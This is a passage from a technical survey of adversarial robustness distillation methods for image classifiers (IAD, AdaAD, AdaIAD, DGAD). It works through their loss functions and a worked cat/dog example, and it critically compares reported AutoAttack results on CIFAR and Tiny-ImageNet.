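Zhu and colleagues recommend β = 0.1, which keeps trust in the teacher close to full. A teacher that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.30, and so is probably wrong, still gets a weight of 0.89. At a probability of 0.01 the weight is 0.63, and the student's own prediction counts for more than half only when the probability falls below 0.001.

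The cat from the earlier example shows how little this changes the student's target. The teacher gives "cat" 0.30 on the attacked image, so α = 0.89. At temperature 1, and with the student's clean prediction held fixed, the two targets combine into a weighted average, as they do in AKD²:

0.89 × (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) + 0.11 × (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) ≈ (0.69, 0.21, 0.10)

ARD's target is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Even with β = 1, averaging shifts it only to (0.63, 0.27, 0.10), because the teacher's and student's predictions on the clean image are already similar.

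A larger change is possible when the teacher is also wrong about the clean image. Zhu and colleagues say the student should trust only itself on such images. Suppose T(x) = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), so the teacher takes the clean cat for a dog, and it gives "cat" only 0.10 on the attacked image. The student's clean prediction is still the correct (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). With the recommended β = 0.1, α is 0.79 and the average target is (0.36, 0.54, 0.10), so the student learns "dog", contrary to the rule. With β = 1, the target is (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) and the student learns "cat".

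The formula also does not distinguish such an image from one that the teacher misclassifies only under attack, because α depends only on the teacher's output on x̃.

Introspection cannot fully replace the teacher. If a student gives the same probabilities for every image, S(x) and S(x̃) are identical and the introspection term is zero, even though the student has learned nothing. TRADES prevents this with a hard label on the clean image. The 2021 loss has no hard label, so the teacher is its only source of information about the classes, and introspection alone can work for only a minority of images.

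### Warm-up

The student's predictions are not yet useful at the start of training, so Zhu and colleagues fix α at 1 for a warm-up period, during which IAD is identical to the method it builds on. They justify the later switch with CIFAR-10 training curves. These show that the student's accuracy on training images attacked with PGD-10 rises steadily, and that combining its predictions with the teacher's gives more accurate guidance than the teacher alone.

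In the ICLR experiments with ResNet-18, IAD-I warms up as plain ARD for 60 of its 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and for 80 on CIFAR-100. The warm-up is only 5 or 10 epochs with WideResNet-34-10 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet.

IAD-I's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 barely changes with the length of the warm-up. It is 48.53% with no warm-up, and 48.37%, 48.44%, 48.66% and 48.57% with 20, 40, 60 and 80 epochs. These differences look like noise, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that ending the warm-up too early gives inadequate robustness.

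### IAD-I and IAD-II

The ICLR version adds introspection to two existing methods. IAD-I builds on ARD, and on CIFAR its loss is

KL(T(x) ‖ S(x̃)) + γ KL(S(x) ‖ S(x̃)), with γ = 1 − α

The teacher's term always has a weight of 1, so a low α increases the weight of the introspection term without reducing the teacher's. For the cat, the teacher's share of the total weight is 1/1.11, or about 90%, and since γ cannot exceed 1, the share never falls below half. In the example where the teacher mistakes the clean cat for a dog, no value of β would make the student predict "cat", because the student's correct answer can at most cancel the teacher's wrong one.

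IAD-II builds on AKD², which shows the attacked image to a robust teacher T and an ordinary teacher N:

λ₁ CE(y, S(x̃)) + λ₂ α KL(T(x̃) ‖ S(x̃)) + λ₃ KL(N(x̃) ‖ S(x̃)) + γ KL(S(x) ‖ S(x̃))

The temperature is 1 here, and the three λ weights are the ones that Chen and colleagues recommended for AKD². This loss does lower the weight of the robust teacher, and there is a better reason to do so than in ARD, because its target T(x̃) is the output that gets worse during training. (The pseudocode in the paper brackets the terms differently, which would halve the weight on introspection.)

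Scaling a consistency term image by image predates IAD. Lee and Chung describe MART, a 2020 method without a teacher, as adding the same KL(S(x) ‖ S(x̃)) term to adversarial training and multiplying it by one minus a weight that depends on the confidence in the correct class. IAD-I takes that confidence from the teacher's output on the attacked image, so it is close to ARD with a MART-like term added.

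### Results under AutoAttack

In all of the main experiments, teacher and student have the same architecture. They therefore test whether distillation can improve a network by training it a second time, and leave open how well IAD transfers robustness from a large network to a small one. The teachers are the checkpoints with the best PGD-10 accuracy on the test set. Zhu and colleagues report these AutoAttack accuracies in the ICLR version, where "AT" marks a teacher that had plain adversarial training:

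| Network and dataset | Teacher's training | Teacher | ARD | AKD² | IAD-I | IAD-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AT | 46.70% | 48.05% | 48.08% | 48.66% | 48.58% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.47% | 49.92% | 48.52% | 50.17% | 48.91% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AT | 21.55% | 23.34% | 23.47% | 23.66% | 24.06% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 23.46% | 25.36% | 24.36% | 25.84% | 24.45% |
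| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | AT | 50.37% | 51.57% | 51.70% | 52.11% | 52.29% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 52.00% | 52.08% | 52.12% | 52.68% | 51.85% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | AT | 27.46% | 27.96% | 27.80% | 28.39% | 27.89% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 26.53% | 27.92% | 27.84% | 28.63% | 28.01% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | AT | 18.04% | 17.60% | 18.18% | 19.16% | 18.64% |
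| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 15.86% | 17.26% | 17.13% | 17.66% | 17.82% |

IAD-I beats ARD in all ten settings, by 0.25 to 1.56 points and by 0.59 on average. IAD-II beats AKD² in nine of the ten, by 0.33 on average. Both usually beat the teacher, but so does ARD, whose average lead over the teacher is almost two thirds of IAD-I's 1.55 points.

The extra robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. IAD-I's clean accuracy is below ARD's in nine of the ten settings, and 0.87 points lower on average. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the AT teacher, it is 82.09%, compared with 83.13% for ARD.

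The margins are small enough that the choice of settings matters. IAD-I's 48.66% in the first row is the best result from the five warm-up lengths above, and IAD-II's 48.58% is the best of its own five runs. Averaged over the five runs, IAD-I reaches 48.51% and IAD-II 48.40%. This reduces IAD-I's lead over ARD from 0.61 to 0.46 points and IAD-II's lead over AKD² from 0.50 to 0.32.

IAD also takes longer to train. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a Tesla V100 graphics processor, an epoch takes 156 seconds with ARD and 182 with IAD-I, which is 17% longer and uses 22% more memory. AKD² takes 147 seconds and IAD-II takes 167. Some of the extra time comes from the student's additional term. IAD-I also needs the teacher's output on every new x̃ to compute α, whereas ARD can run the teacher once on the clean images and store its outputs. This extra computation would grow with a teacher much larger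 than the student.

### Stronger baselines in the second version

The June 2021 version of the paper reported a much larger lead for IAD on the harder datasets, mostly because ARD scored so poorly there. With WideResNet-34-10 and an AT teacher on CIFAR-100, ARD scored 16.36% under AutoAttack and IAD 29.11%. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the large network had fitted the teacher's unreliable predictions as if they were noisy labels. In the ICLR version, ARD scores 27.96% in the same setting and IAD-I 28.39%, so the lead fell from nearly 13 percentage points to 0.43. ARD relied on its teacher in the same way in both versions, which makes the noisy-label explanation hard to maintain.

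The same thing happened on Tiny-ImageNet. ARD's 4.17% was the most extreme example of a student apparently harmed by its teacher. Zhu and colleagues raised it to 17.60% with the same teacher by adding a hard-label term on the clean image. They give the term's weight for IAD-I as 0.9 in one sentence and 0.1 in the next.

### Whether selective trust produced the gain

IAD adds a TRADES-like consistency term and weights it for each image according to the teacher's performance. The three-case argument supports the per-image weighting. The consistency term would probably raise robustness even with the same weight for every image, as it does in TRADES. Several experiments in the appendix of the ICLR version help to separate the effects of the two changes.

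One experiment compares IAD-I with a variant called IAD-I-Down, which multiplies the teacher's term by α and so trusts the teacher only in part. The variant has lower PGD-20 accuracy than IAD-I on CIFAR-10 (51.77% against 52.14%), CIFAR-100 (27.32% against 27.40%) and Tiny-ImageNet (22.68% against 23.40%). Zhu and colleagues conclude that full weight on the teacher is better, and use it for IAD-I throughout. The result is odd for a paper about unreliable teachers, since trusting the teacher less made the student slightly less robust.

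The AutoAttack results are more mixed. IAD-I-Down has the same loss as the 2021 version of IAD, and its clean and PGD-20 accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 match figures published in 2021 to the last digit, so these are almost certainly the same runs. The 2021 version also lists their AutoAttack accuracies, which are 48.59% on CIFAR-10, 0.07 points below IAD-I, and 23.96% on CIFAR-100, 0.30 points above it.

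The pattern holds for the larger network and for the TRADES teachers. Both versions of the paper use teachers with identical scores, so their main results are roughly comparable. The 2021 loss trails IAD-I by 0.02 to 0.39 points in all four CIFAR-10 settings and leads it by 0.26 to 0.72 points in all four CIFAR-100 settings. Teachers make many more mistakes on CIFAR-100, so partial trust should help there, and this lead is the best evidence in either version that it does. However, the warm-ups also changed between versions. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the warm-up went from 20 epochs to 80, so some of the difference may come from how long introspection was active.

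The effect of β on a ResNet-18 with an AT teacher on CIFAR-10, without warm-up, is another test:

| β | 2021 loss, clean | 2021 loss, AutoAttack | IAD-I, clean | IAD-I, PGD-20 | IAD-I, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83.16% | 48.20% | 82.76% | 51.49% | 48.26% |
| 0.05 | 82.82% | 48.19% | 82.72% | 51.51% | 48.73% |
| 0.1 | 82.32% | 48.30% | 82.70% | 51.75% | 48.53% |
| 0.5 | 80.39% | 49.01% | 80.66% | 52.36% | 48.43% |
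| 1 | 78.61% | 49.21% | 80.79% | 52.64% | 48.61% |

At β = 0.01 both losses are almost identical to ARD, which scores 48.05%, so a difference of 0.2 points means little. As β goes from 0.01 to 1, IAD-I's PGD-20 accuracy rises by 1.15 points, while its AutoAttack accuracy fluctuates within half a point. If the method depended on spotting the teacher's mistakes, its accuracy should be more sensitive to β, which controls how strongly it reacts to them.

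The 2021 loss does respond to β. At β = 1, where the teacher loses its weight on images it gets wrong, AutoAttack accuracy is one point higher than at β = 0.01. But clean accuracy is 4.55 points lower, and the result is worse on both measures than TRADES without a teacher, which has 81.26% clean accuracy and 49.47% AutoAttack accuracy in the same paper. Taking weight away from this teacher seems to gradually turn the method into a poor version of TRADES.

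Zhu and colleagues also replaced the adaptive γ with constants, so that every image gets the same amount of introspection. The next table gives their results for IAD-I, with ARD as the case γ = 0. It includes the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which works on the gap between the correct class's raw score and its strongest rival's:

| γ | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ARD) | 83.13% | 51.36% | 50.37% |
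| 1 − α (IAD-I) | 82.09% | 52.14% | 50.74% |
| 0.5 | 81.46% | 52.77% | 50.67% |
| 1 | 80.04% | 54.14% | 50.88% |
| 2 | 77.59% | 55.64% | 50.72% |
| 4 | 77.34% | 55.78% | 51.29% |

More introspection raises PGD-20 accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, as raising λ does in TRADES. From γ = 0 to γ = 4, the student gains 4.42 points against PGD-20 but only 0.92 against C&W, and it loses 5.79 points of clean accuracy. The gain against C&W is probably smaller because the consistency term flattens the student's predictions. When predictions are flat, PGD's cross-entropy loss pushes toward all the wrong classes at once, while C&W targets the nearest one.

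The adaptive versions lie almost on the straight line between the two rows around them. Compared with ARD, a constant γ of 0.5 raises PGD-20 accuracy by 1.41 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.67 points. IAD-I gets 55% of that gain with 62% of that loss. For IAD-II, measured from AKD², the figures are 43% and 41%. If choosing γ for each image helped, the adaptive versions should do clearly better than the line, and they don't. These are single runs on one dataset with an easily fooled attack, so a small benefit is still possible. A constant γ near 0.1, roughly what the cat receives, would have been the natural control, but the constants in the experiment start at 0.5.

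Lowering trust in the teacher without adding introspection raised AKD²'s accuracy by only 0.13 points under PGD-20 and 0.04 points under C&W. IAD-II, which also uses introspection, gained 0.49 points over AKD² under PGD-20, so introspection accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

Temperature has a larger effect than introspection, at least under PGD. ARD's PGD-20 accuracy rises from 51.36% to 55.81% when τ falls from 1 to 0.1, with no loss of clean accuracy. Introspection adds 0.30 to 0.87 points at the four temperatures from 1 to 100 but nothing at 0.1, where IAD-I reaches 55.71%. Zhu and colleagues recommend τ of 1 or more and give no AutoAttack figures for 0.1. The PGD gain may overstate the improvement in robustness, because training at a low temperature lets the student learn small logits, which produce flat predictions when it is attacked at τ = 1.

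The main evidence for IAD is that it beat ARD under AutoAttack in all ten comparisons, which covered three datasets, two ways of training the teacher and three architectures. This is unlikely to be luck, even if tuning on the test set inflates some of the wins. Introspection is also easy to add, and the CIFAR-100 comparison between the two versions suggests that reducing trust can help where teachers are often wrong. But the results fall short of what the method's name and argument imply. Most of the measured gain looks like the exchange of clean accuracy for robustness that TRADES already offered, and ARD with a small constant consistency term could probably have achieved much of it.

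IAD nevertheless became a standard baseline. *ARDIR* (2022), which distils a teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs, treats IAD as the state of the art for distillation between networks of the same architecture, and reports more robust students than IAD's. A 2023 method whose attack targets disagreement between teacher and student also had a version with IAD's weighting. The reported difference between the two versions was about one point, but *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) reran both and found a smaller difference. When Lee and Chung tried ARD and IAD with fifteen public teachers, most of them much larger than the student, IAD was on average no more robust than ARD.

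## Attacks that maximise teacher–student disagreement (2023)

IAD changed how much the student trusts its teacher on an attacked image, but it did not change the attack. Huang, Chen and colleagues did so in 2023 in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*. Their method, adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), searches around each training image for the point where teacher and student disagree most, then trains the student to match the teacher there. The search can also cover a region much larger than the perturbation budget, and AdaAD gets its highest scores this way.

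### Agreement at every point

Huang and colleagues start from an ideal: the student should give the same probabilities as the teacher on a training image and on every perturbed version of it. If D measures the distance between two probability vectors, the quantity to minimise is

∫ ∫ D(T(x + δ), S(x + δ)) dδ dx

Here δ is the perturbation. The inner integral covers the ε-ball, the set of all perturbations within the budget, and the outer one covers all images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so δ has 3,072 coordinates and no computer can cover the ball. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the inner integral with the largest disagreement in the ball:

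min over the weights of S, of the average over x, of [ max over δ of D(T(x + δ), S(x + δ)) ]

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a student whose largest disagreement is small must agree closely with the teacher throughout the ball.

Sampling random perturbations would estimate the original integral more directly, but random noise of this size barely changes a robust network's output. Training on it would probably resemble plain distillation on clean images, which produced student networks with little robustness in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments when the teacher was large.

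The ideal also limits the student, because a student that met it perfectly would be a copy of the teacher, with the same clean and robust accuracy.

### The search and the loss

With the KL divergence as the distance, AdaAD becomes:

- Inner search: find the x̃ = x + δ that maximises KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x + δ))
- Outer loss: (1 − α) KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + α KL(T(x̃) ‖ S(x̃))

Huang and colleagues put the student first in both formulas, while Lee and Chung put the target first in the same losses. Huang and colleagues set α = 1, which removes the clean term. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* tested lower values with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. Lowering α to 0.25 raised clean accuracy from 64.43% to 66.48% but reduced AutoAttack accuracy from 27.82% to 25.51%.

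The search uses PGD, but both networks' outputs now change as δ changes. If zₖ is the student's raw score for class k and vₖ is the teacher's, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

Σ (Sₖ − Tₖ) ∇zₖ + Σ Tₖ (ln(Tₖ / Sₖ) − KL) ∇vₖ

with everything evaluated at x + δ and the temperature at 1. The first sum moves the student's output away from the teacher's, and the second moves the teacher's output away from the student's. RSLAD's search has only the first sum, with T fixed at its clean value T(x), so it never runs the teacher during the attack. AdaAD runs the teacher forwards and backwards at each of ten steps, which makes training several times slower.

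The cat example shows how differently the searches behave. The teacher's clean answer is still (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for cat, dog and frog. Suppose that the attack can reach four images, on which the two networks give these probabilities:

| Reachable image | T(x̃) | S(x̃) | Cross-entropy (ARD) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x̃)) (RSLAD) | KL(T(x̃) ‖ S(x̃)) (AdaAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both predict "dog" | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 1.61 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
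| Only the student predicts "dog" | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | 1.20 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Only the teacher predicts "dog" | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Both predict "cat", the student with more confidence | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

ARD and RSLAD choose the image that fools both networks. AdaAD chooses the image that both classify correctly, and ranks the one that fools both last because the networks nearly agree on it. The outer loss then lowers the student's confidence in "cat" from 0.90 towards 0.60. This example illustrates Huang and colleagues' point that the inputs AdaAD finds need not be adversarial.

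Avoiding images that fool both networks matters when T(x̃) is the target. Goldblum and colleagues had tried that target with an ordinary attack and rejected it. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* repeated the comparison with AdaAD on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 student and three teachers. Replacing AdaAD's search with a PGD attack on the student alone reduced AutoAttack accuracy from 28.06% to 25.62%, from 27.81% to 26.57% and from 26.89% to 23.37%. RSLAD, which keeps the fixed target, scored 26.76%, 26.94% and 25.27% with the same teachers. T(x̃) was therefore a worse target than the fixed one with an ordinary attack, but a better one with AdaAD's search. This is probably because an ordinary attack on the student often fools the teacher too, so the student learns from a wrong answer.

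### The upper-bound argument

AdaAD's outer loss minimises a lower bound on the maximum disagreement between teacher and student, because PGD returns one point in the ball and the disagreement there cannot exceed the maximum. Huang and colleagues describe the inner search as finding the upper bound of the disagreement and the outer loss as minimising it, which would be true if PGD found the real maximum.

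Ordinary adversarial training has the same gap. *Certified Training* (2022) describes adversarial training as optimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training, which aims for provable robustness, instead optimises an upper bound, computed by propagating the limits of the input region through the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) makes the same distinction.

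*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains why the direction of the error matters. Minimising a lower bound can draw the optimiser towards weights where the bound is loose, because the loss looks better there than it is, whereas a loose upper bound makes the loss look worse and so steers the optimiser away. AdaAD therefore risks producing a student that still disagrees with its teacher, but on inputs that PGD has trouble finding.

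There is little sign that this happened on a large scale, since most of AdaAD's gains appear under AutoAttack as well as PGD. A point found by PGD should show more disagreement than a typical point in the ball, so training on it still serves the original aim. But the claim that AdaAD controls disagreement everywhere is too strong.

*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* also measured the distance between student and teacher outputs on CIFAR-100 images with uniform random noise added within the perturbation budget. AdaAD students were closer to the teacher than RSLAD students with two of the three teachers (0.179 against 0.190 and 0.135 against 0.169), but further away with the third (0.250 against 0.223). AdaAD therefore usually came slightly closer to its stated goal than RSLAD did.

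### Why a fixed target might over-smooth the student

According to Huang and colleagues' conference slides, the goal for every x in the ball around a training image x₀ is S(x) = T(x₀) in RSLAD and S(x) = T(x) in AdaAD.

Huang and colleagues' case against the fixed target extends an argument from *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) about ordinary adversarial training. A robust classifier needs only to keep the same predicted class across the ball, but the usual training loss pushes the whole probability vector to stay the same. They call this condition local invariance. The 2022 paper argues that the true class probabilities are not locally invariant. For instance, a slightly degraded picture of a cat should be slightly less certain to be a cat. The paper attributes the conflict between robustness and accuracy to imposing local invariance.

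Huang and colleagues point out that RSLAD's soft label also stays constant across the ball. A network trained this way becomes too smooth, so its output varies too little between inputs and its clean accuracy falls. The dataset has no labels for perturbed images, so AdaAD uses T(x + δ) to estimate the true probabilities there. Because the teacher's output varies within the ball, the student's can vary with it.

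The cat example supports half of this argument. On the image that both networks misclassify, the teacher's probability for "cat" falls to 0.30. RSLAD trains a much smaller network to keep it at 0.70, which is hard, and a student may manage it only by becoming flatter everywhere. However, the picture still shows a cat, so RSLAD's target is the correct one. T(x + δ) is a better estimate of the true probabilities only where the teacher's prediction shifts a little, and a worse one where the prediction flips to another class.

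### Reported results

Huang and colleagues tested AdaAD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students. The CIFAR-10 teachers were a WideResNet-34-10 with 87.20% clean and 51.79% AutoAttack accuracy, and a WideResNet-34-20 with 86.03% and 57.71%. The CIFAR-100 teacher, another WideResNet-34-10, had 64.07% clean and 30.57% AutoAttack accuracy. All the distillation methods trained for 200 epochs, and the search took ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. The figures come from the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. In the last row, teacher and student are both ResNet-18s.

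| Student and dataset | Teacher | TRADES | ARD | IAD | RSLAD | AdaAD | AdaIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.79% | 49.21% | 48.62% | 48.82% | 48.45% | 50.06% | 50.74% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 49.21% | 48.07% | 49.85% | 48.66% | 51.37% | 52.96% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 51.79% | 45.67% | 46.48% | 45.66% | 47.18% | 47.97% | 46.03% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 45.67% | 44.04% | 47.11% | 46.75% | 47.66% | 49.29% |
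| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 25.02% | 26.04% | 26.84% | 27.77% | 26.74% | 27.98% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 21.82% | 24.20% | 24.07% | 24.56% | 25.91% | 26.43% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, self-distillation | 49.34% | 49.21% | 46.61% | 48.20% | 49.06% | 49.61% | 50.19% |

All the figures are AutoAttack accuracies. (AdaIAD, in the last column, combines AdaAD with IAD's partial trust.)

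AdaAD beats RSLAD by 0.55 to 2.71 points in six of the seven rows and trails by 1.03 points in the other, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Its advantage in clean accuracy is larger and more consistent, at 1.2 to 5.4 points in all seven rows. For example, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the weaker teacher, AdaAD reaches 86.75% and RSLAD 83.60%. The argument about over-smoothing predicts this advantage in clean accuracy, which is the best evidence for it.

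*Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024) reports the same pattern on Tiny-ImageNet. The PreActResNet-18 teacher had 46.04% clean and 15.45% AutoAttack accuracy. The AdaAD student reached 47.54% and 17.41%, and the RSLAD student 40.83% and 17.05%. AdaAD therefore beat RSLAD by almost seven points in clean accuracy but by less than half a point in AutoAttack accuracy.

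The robustness gains on CIFAR-10 should be discounted somewhat because the RSLAD baseline is weak. With ResNet-18 it scores below TRADES, which has no teacher, although Zi and colleagues had reported 51.49% for RSLAD with a teacher at 53.08%. Huang and colleagues trained RSLAD for 200 epochs instead of 300 and set α = 1, which removed its clean term. In *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a teacher at 56.94%, RSLAD reached 52.13% and AdaAD 52.79%. Lee and Chung later found AdaAD ahead of RSLAD with all fifteen of their teachers, so its advantage for ResNet-18 is real but smaller than the first results suggested.

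The case for AdaAD is weaker with MobileNetV2. Huang and colleagues found AdaAD 1.35 points ahead of RSLAD on CIFAR-100, but in the later experiments it was 1.8 to 2.4 points behind with all three teachers. A smaller network may have more trouble following a target that changes from point to point.

Huang and colleagues also say that AdaAD avoids robust saturation, because its students improve when the teacher does. With ResNet-18, the stronger CIFAR-10 teacher raised AdaAD's accuracy by 1.31 points and RSLAD's by only 0.21. With MobileNetV2, however, AdaAD's accuracy fell by 0.31 points. The two teachers differ in architecture and training recipe as well as robustness, so comparing them cannot settle whether AdaAD avoids saturation.

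In the self-distillation test, Huang and colleagues compare AdaIAD's 50.19% with 47.69% for plain adversarial training. Park and Min reprint the figures for AdaAD and the earlier methods, and describe the teacher as a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, which scores 49.34%. AdaAD gained 0.27 points over that teacher, and AdaIAD gained 0.85.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 students with adversarial images generated using other networks. AdaAD kept more accuracy than most methods, but IAD beat it in all four tests that used PGD or a one-step gradient attack. In another test, they changed the networks' weights along ten random directions and measured how fast the adversarial loss rose, since a sharp rise tends to accompany robust overfitting. Between epochs 100 and 180, the rise became sharper for plain adversarial training and hardly changed for AdaAD. The other distillation methods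 showed a trend similar to AdaAD's, so this benefit is not specific to AdaAD's search.

### A larger search radius

In ordinary adversarial training, the search radius normally equals the perturbation budget used in the test. Huang and colleagues tried radii of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 in training and kept the test at 8/255. The student was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | AdaAD, radius 8/255 | AdaAD, radius 32/255 |
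|---|---|---|
| 51.79% | 50.06% | 52.86% |
| 57.71% | 51.37% | 54.23% |

AdaAD's clean accuracy stayed almost the same as the radius grew. At 32/255, every other method fell below 60% clean accuracy and 40% AutoAttack accuracy.

The fixed target causes the collapse. A search with a radius of 32/255 can change an image a great deal, but ARD and RSLAD still train the student to match the teacher's output on the original image. A small network cannot do this, and it loses accuracy on clean images when trained to do so. AdaAD only trains the student to match the teacher's output on the changed image.

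It is less obvious why the larger radius helps. The teacher was not trained to resist such large perturbations, so it must misclassify many of the images that the wider search finds, and the student learns those errors, although the test does not include images perturbed that far. One plausible explanation is that the student can learn from these images where the teacher's decision boundary lies. For an image that the teacher classifies robustly, the boundary is outside the 8/255 ball, so a search confined to the ball finds points on only one side of it. A wider search finds points on both sides, and the student can learn to put its own boundary at a similar distance.

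With the weaker teacher, the student is 1.07 points more robust than the teacher itself. AdaAD trains the student to match its teacher, and a perfect copy would score 51.79%, so the gain must come from ways in which the two networks differ. The student may be too small to reproduce some irregularities in the teacher's decision boundary that AutoAttack exploits, though Huang and colleagues do not test this. With the stronger teacher, the student is 3.48 points less robust than the teacher.

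Huang and colleagues call the AdaAD student's 54.23% a top-rank result on RobustBench. The leaderboard does not list the student, but its score is 1.75 points above that of the best listed ResNet-18 trained without extra data.

### Teacher errors at the chosen point

With α = 1, neither the search nor the loss uses the correct label. If the teacher misclassifies x̃, the student learns the mistake, and, unlike in AKD², the loss has no hard-label term to counteract it.

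The search can even favour such errors. In the table of four images, the disagreement is 0.21 both when only the student predicts "dog" and when only the teacher does. AdaAD treats the two cases alike, but training corrects the student in the first case and moves a correct student towards "dog" in the second. The second sum in the gradient makes the teacher's error more likely, because it changes the image in whatever way drives the teacher's output from the student's, including by fooling the teacher. RSLAD would do no harm here, since its target is the teacher's correct answer on the clean image.

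The teachers' test accuracies give a rough idea of how often this could happen. An attack within the budget can make the weaker CIFAR-10 teacher wrong on at least 48% of test images, and the CIFAR-100 teacher on at least 69%. The figures for training images are probably lower, and AdaAD's search will often choose a different point from the one that fools the teacher. Park and Min, who use AdaAD as their baseline, argue that giving every image the same weight passes the teacher's mistakes to the student.

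The results do not clearly show that copying the teacher's errors hurts the student. If it did, AdaAD should do worst on CIFAR-100, where the teacher is wrong most often. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments on that dataset, AdaAD loses to RSLAD with ResNet-18 but beats it with MobileNetV2, and later runs reversed both results.

### AdaIAD

Huang and colleagues knew of the problem and proposed a variant, AdaIAD, which combines AdaAD with the partial trust in Zhu and colleagues' IAD. They describe the combination in words, without a formula. IAD's trust weight depends on the correct class, so AdaIAD uses the true label in training again, to set how much the teacher counts.

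The effect on a single image is small if the exponent β has its recommended value of 0.1. At the point where only the teacher predicts "dog", T(x̃) = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10). If the student's clean prediction is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the combined target is about (0.33, 0.57, 0.10), so the student still learns "dog". This is true both in the 2021 version of IAD, where the teacher's weight shrinks, and in IAD-I, where it stays at 1.

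In Huang and colleagues' experiments, AdaIAD nevertheless beat AdaAD in six of the seven settings, by 0.52 to 1.63 points. The largest gains came with the stronger CIFAR-10 teacher, where accuracy rose from 51.37% to 52.96% for ResNet-18 and from 47.66% to 49.29% for MobileNetV2. The exception was MobileNetV2 with the weaker teacher, where accuracy fell from 47.97% to 46.03%, below both RSLAD and ARD. IAD was also 0.82 points worse than ARD for that pair, so partial trust hurt this student with either kind of attack.

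On CIFAR-10, the gains were larger with the more robust teacher for both students. The reasoning behind partial trust predicts the opposite, because a teacher that makes more mistakes should leave more for partial trust to correct.

The gains also mostly disappeared when others ran the two methods. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* reproduced the ResNet-18 setting with the stronger CIFAR-10 teacher, and AdaAD scored 52.47% and AdaIAD 52.30%. On CIFAR-100, they scored 27.81% and 27.83%. The paper reports both methods for thirteen combinations of student, teacher and dataset. AdaIAD was ahead in seven, and its average advantage across all thirteen was 0.07 points. AdaAD's own score in the reproduced CIFAR-10 setting was 1.10 points higher than Huang and colleagues had reported. Chance variation between runs would not explain a gap that large, since the standard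 deviation across Lee and Chung's three runs of AdaAD never exceeded half a point. Differences in implementation can therefore change scores by about as much as the improvement that Huang and colleagues credited to partial trust.

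## Correcting wrong teacher labels and improving the attack search (2023 to 2025)

AdaAD trains the student to match the teacher at the point where the two disagree most, even if the teacher is wrong there. Several later methods keep the teacher fixed but change how the student learns from it. DGAD corrects the teacher's wrong labels, while IGDM and MMARD change the points where training compares the two networks.

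### DGAD: splitting the images and swapping labels

Park and Min presented dynamic guidance adversarial distillation (DGAD) at the ECCV conference in 2024. It makes three changes to AdaAD.

The first change trains the student on the attacked image, as in AdaAD, only when the teacher classifies the clean image correctly. Otherwise, the student trains on the clean image alone. Park and Min cite earlier work on adversarial training, including MART, which found that attacking images the network already misclassifies can worsen overfitting. The student probably loses little by skipping these attacks, because an image counts as robust only if the network also classifies the clean version correctly.

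The second change is label swapping. When the teacher's top class is wrong, DGAD exchanges its probability with that of the correct class. The third is a consistency term that pulls the student's clean and attacked predictions together, since the student otherwise sees some images only clean and others only attacked. With T̂ for the teacher's output after any swap, the losses are:

- Teacher right on x: KL(T̂(x̃) ‖ S(x̃)), where x̃ comes from AdaAD's search
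- Teacher wrong on x: KL(T̂(x) ‖ S(x))
- All images: β ‖S(x) − S(x̃)‖₂

The last expression is the straight-line distance between the two probability vectors. The weight β is 5 for ResNet-18, 10 for MobileNetV2 and 15 for PreActResNet-18.

In the cat example, the swap turns T(x̃) = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) into (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The student predicts (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) on the attacked image, so the push from "dog" to "cat" grows from 0.10 to 0.40, close to the 0.50 that ARD gets from T(x). A student that matches the new target answers "cat".

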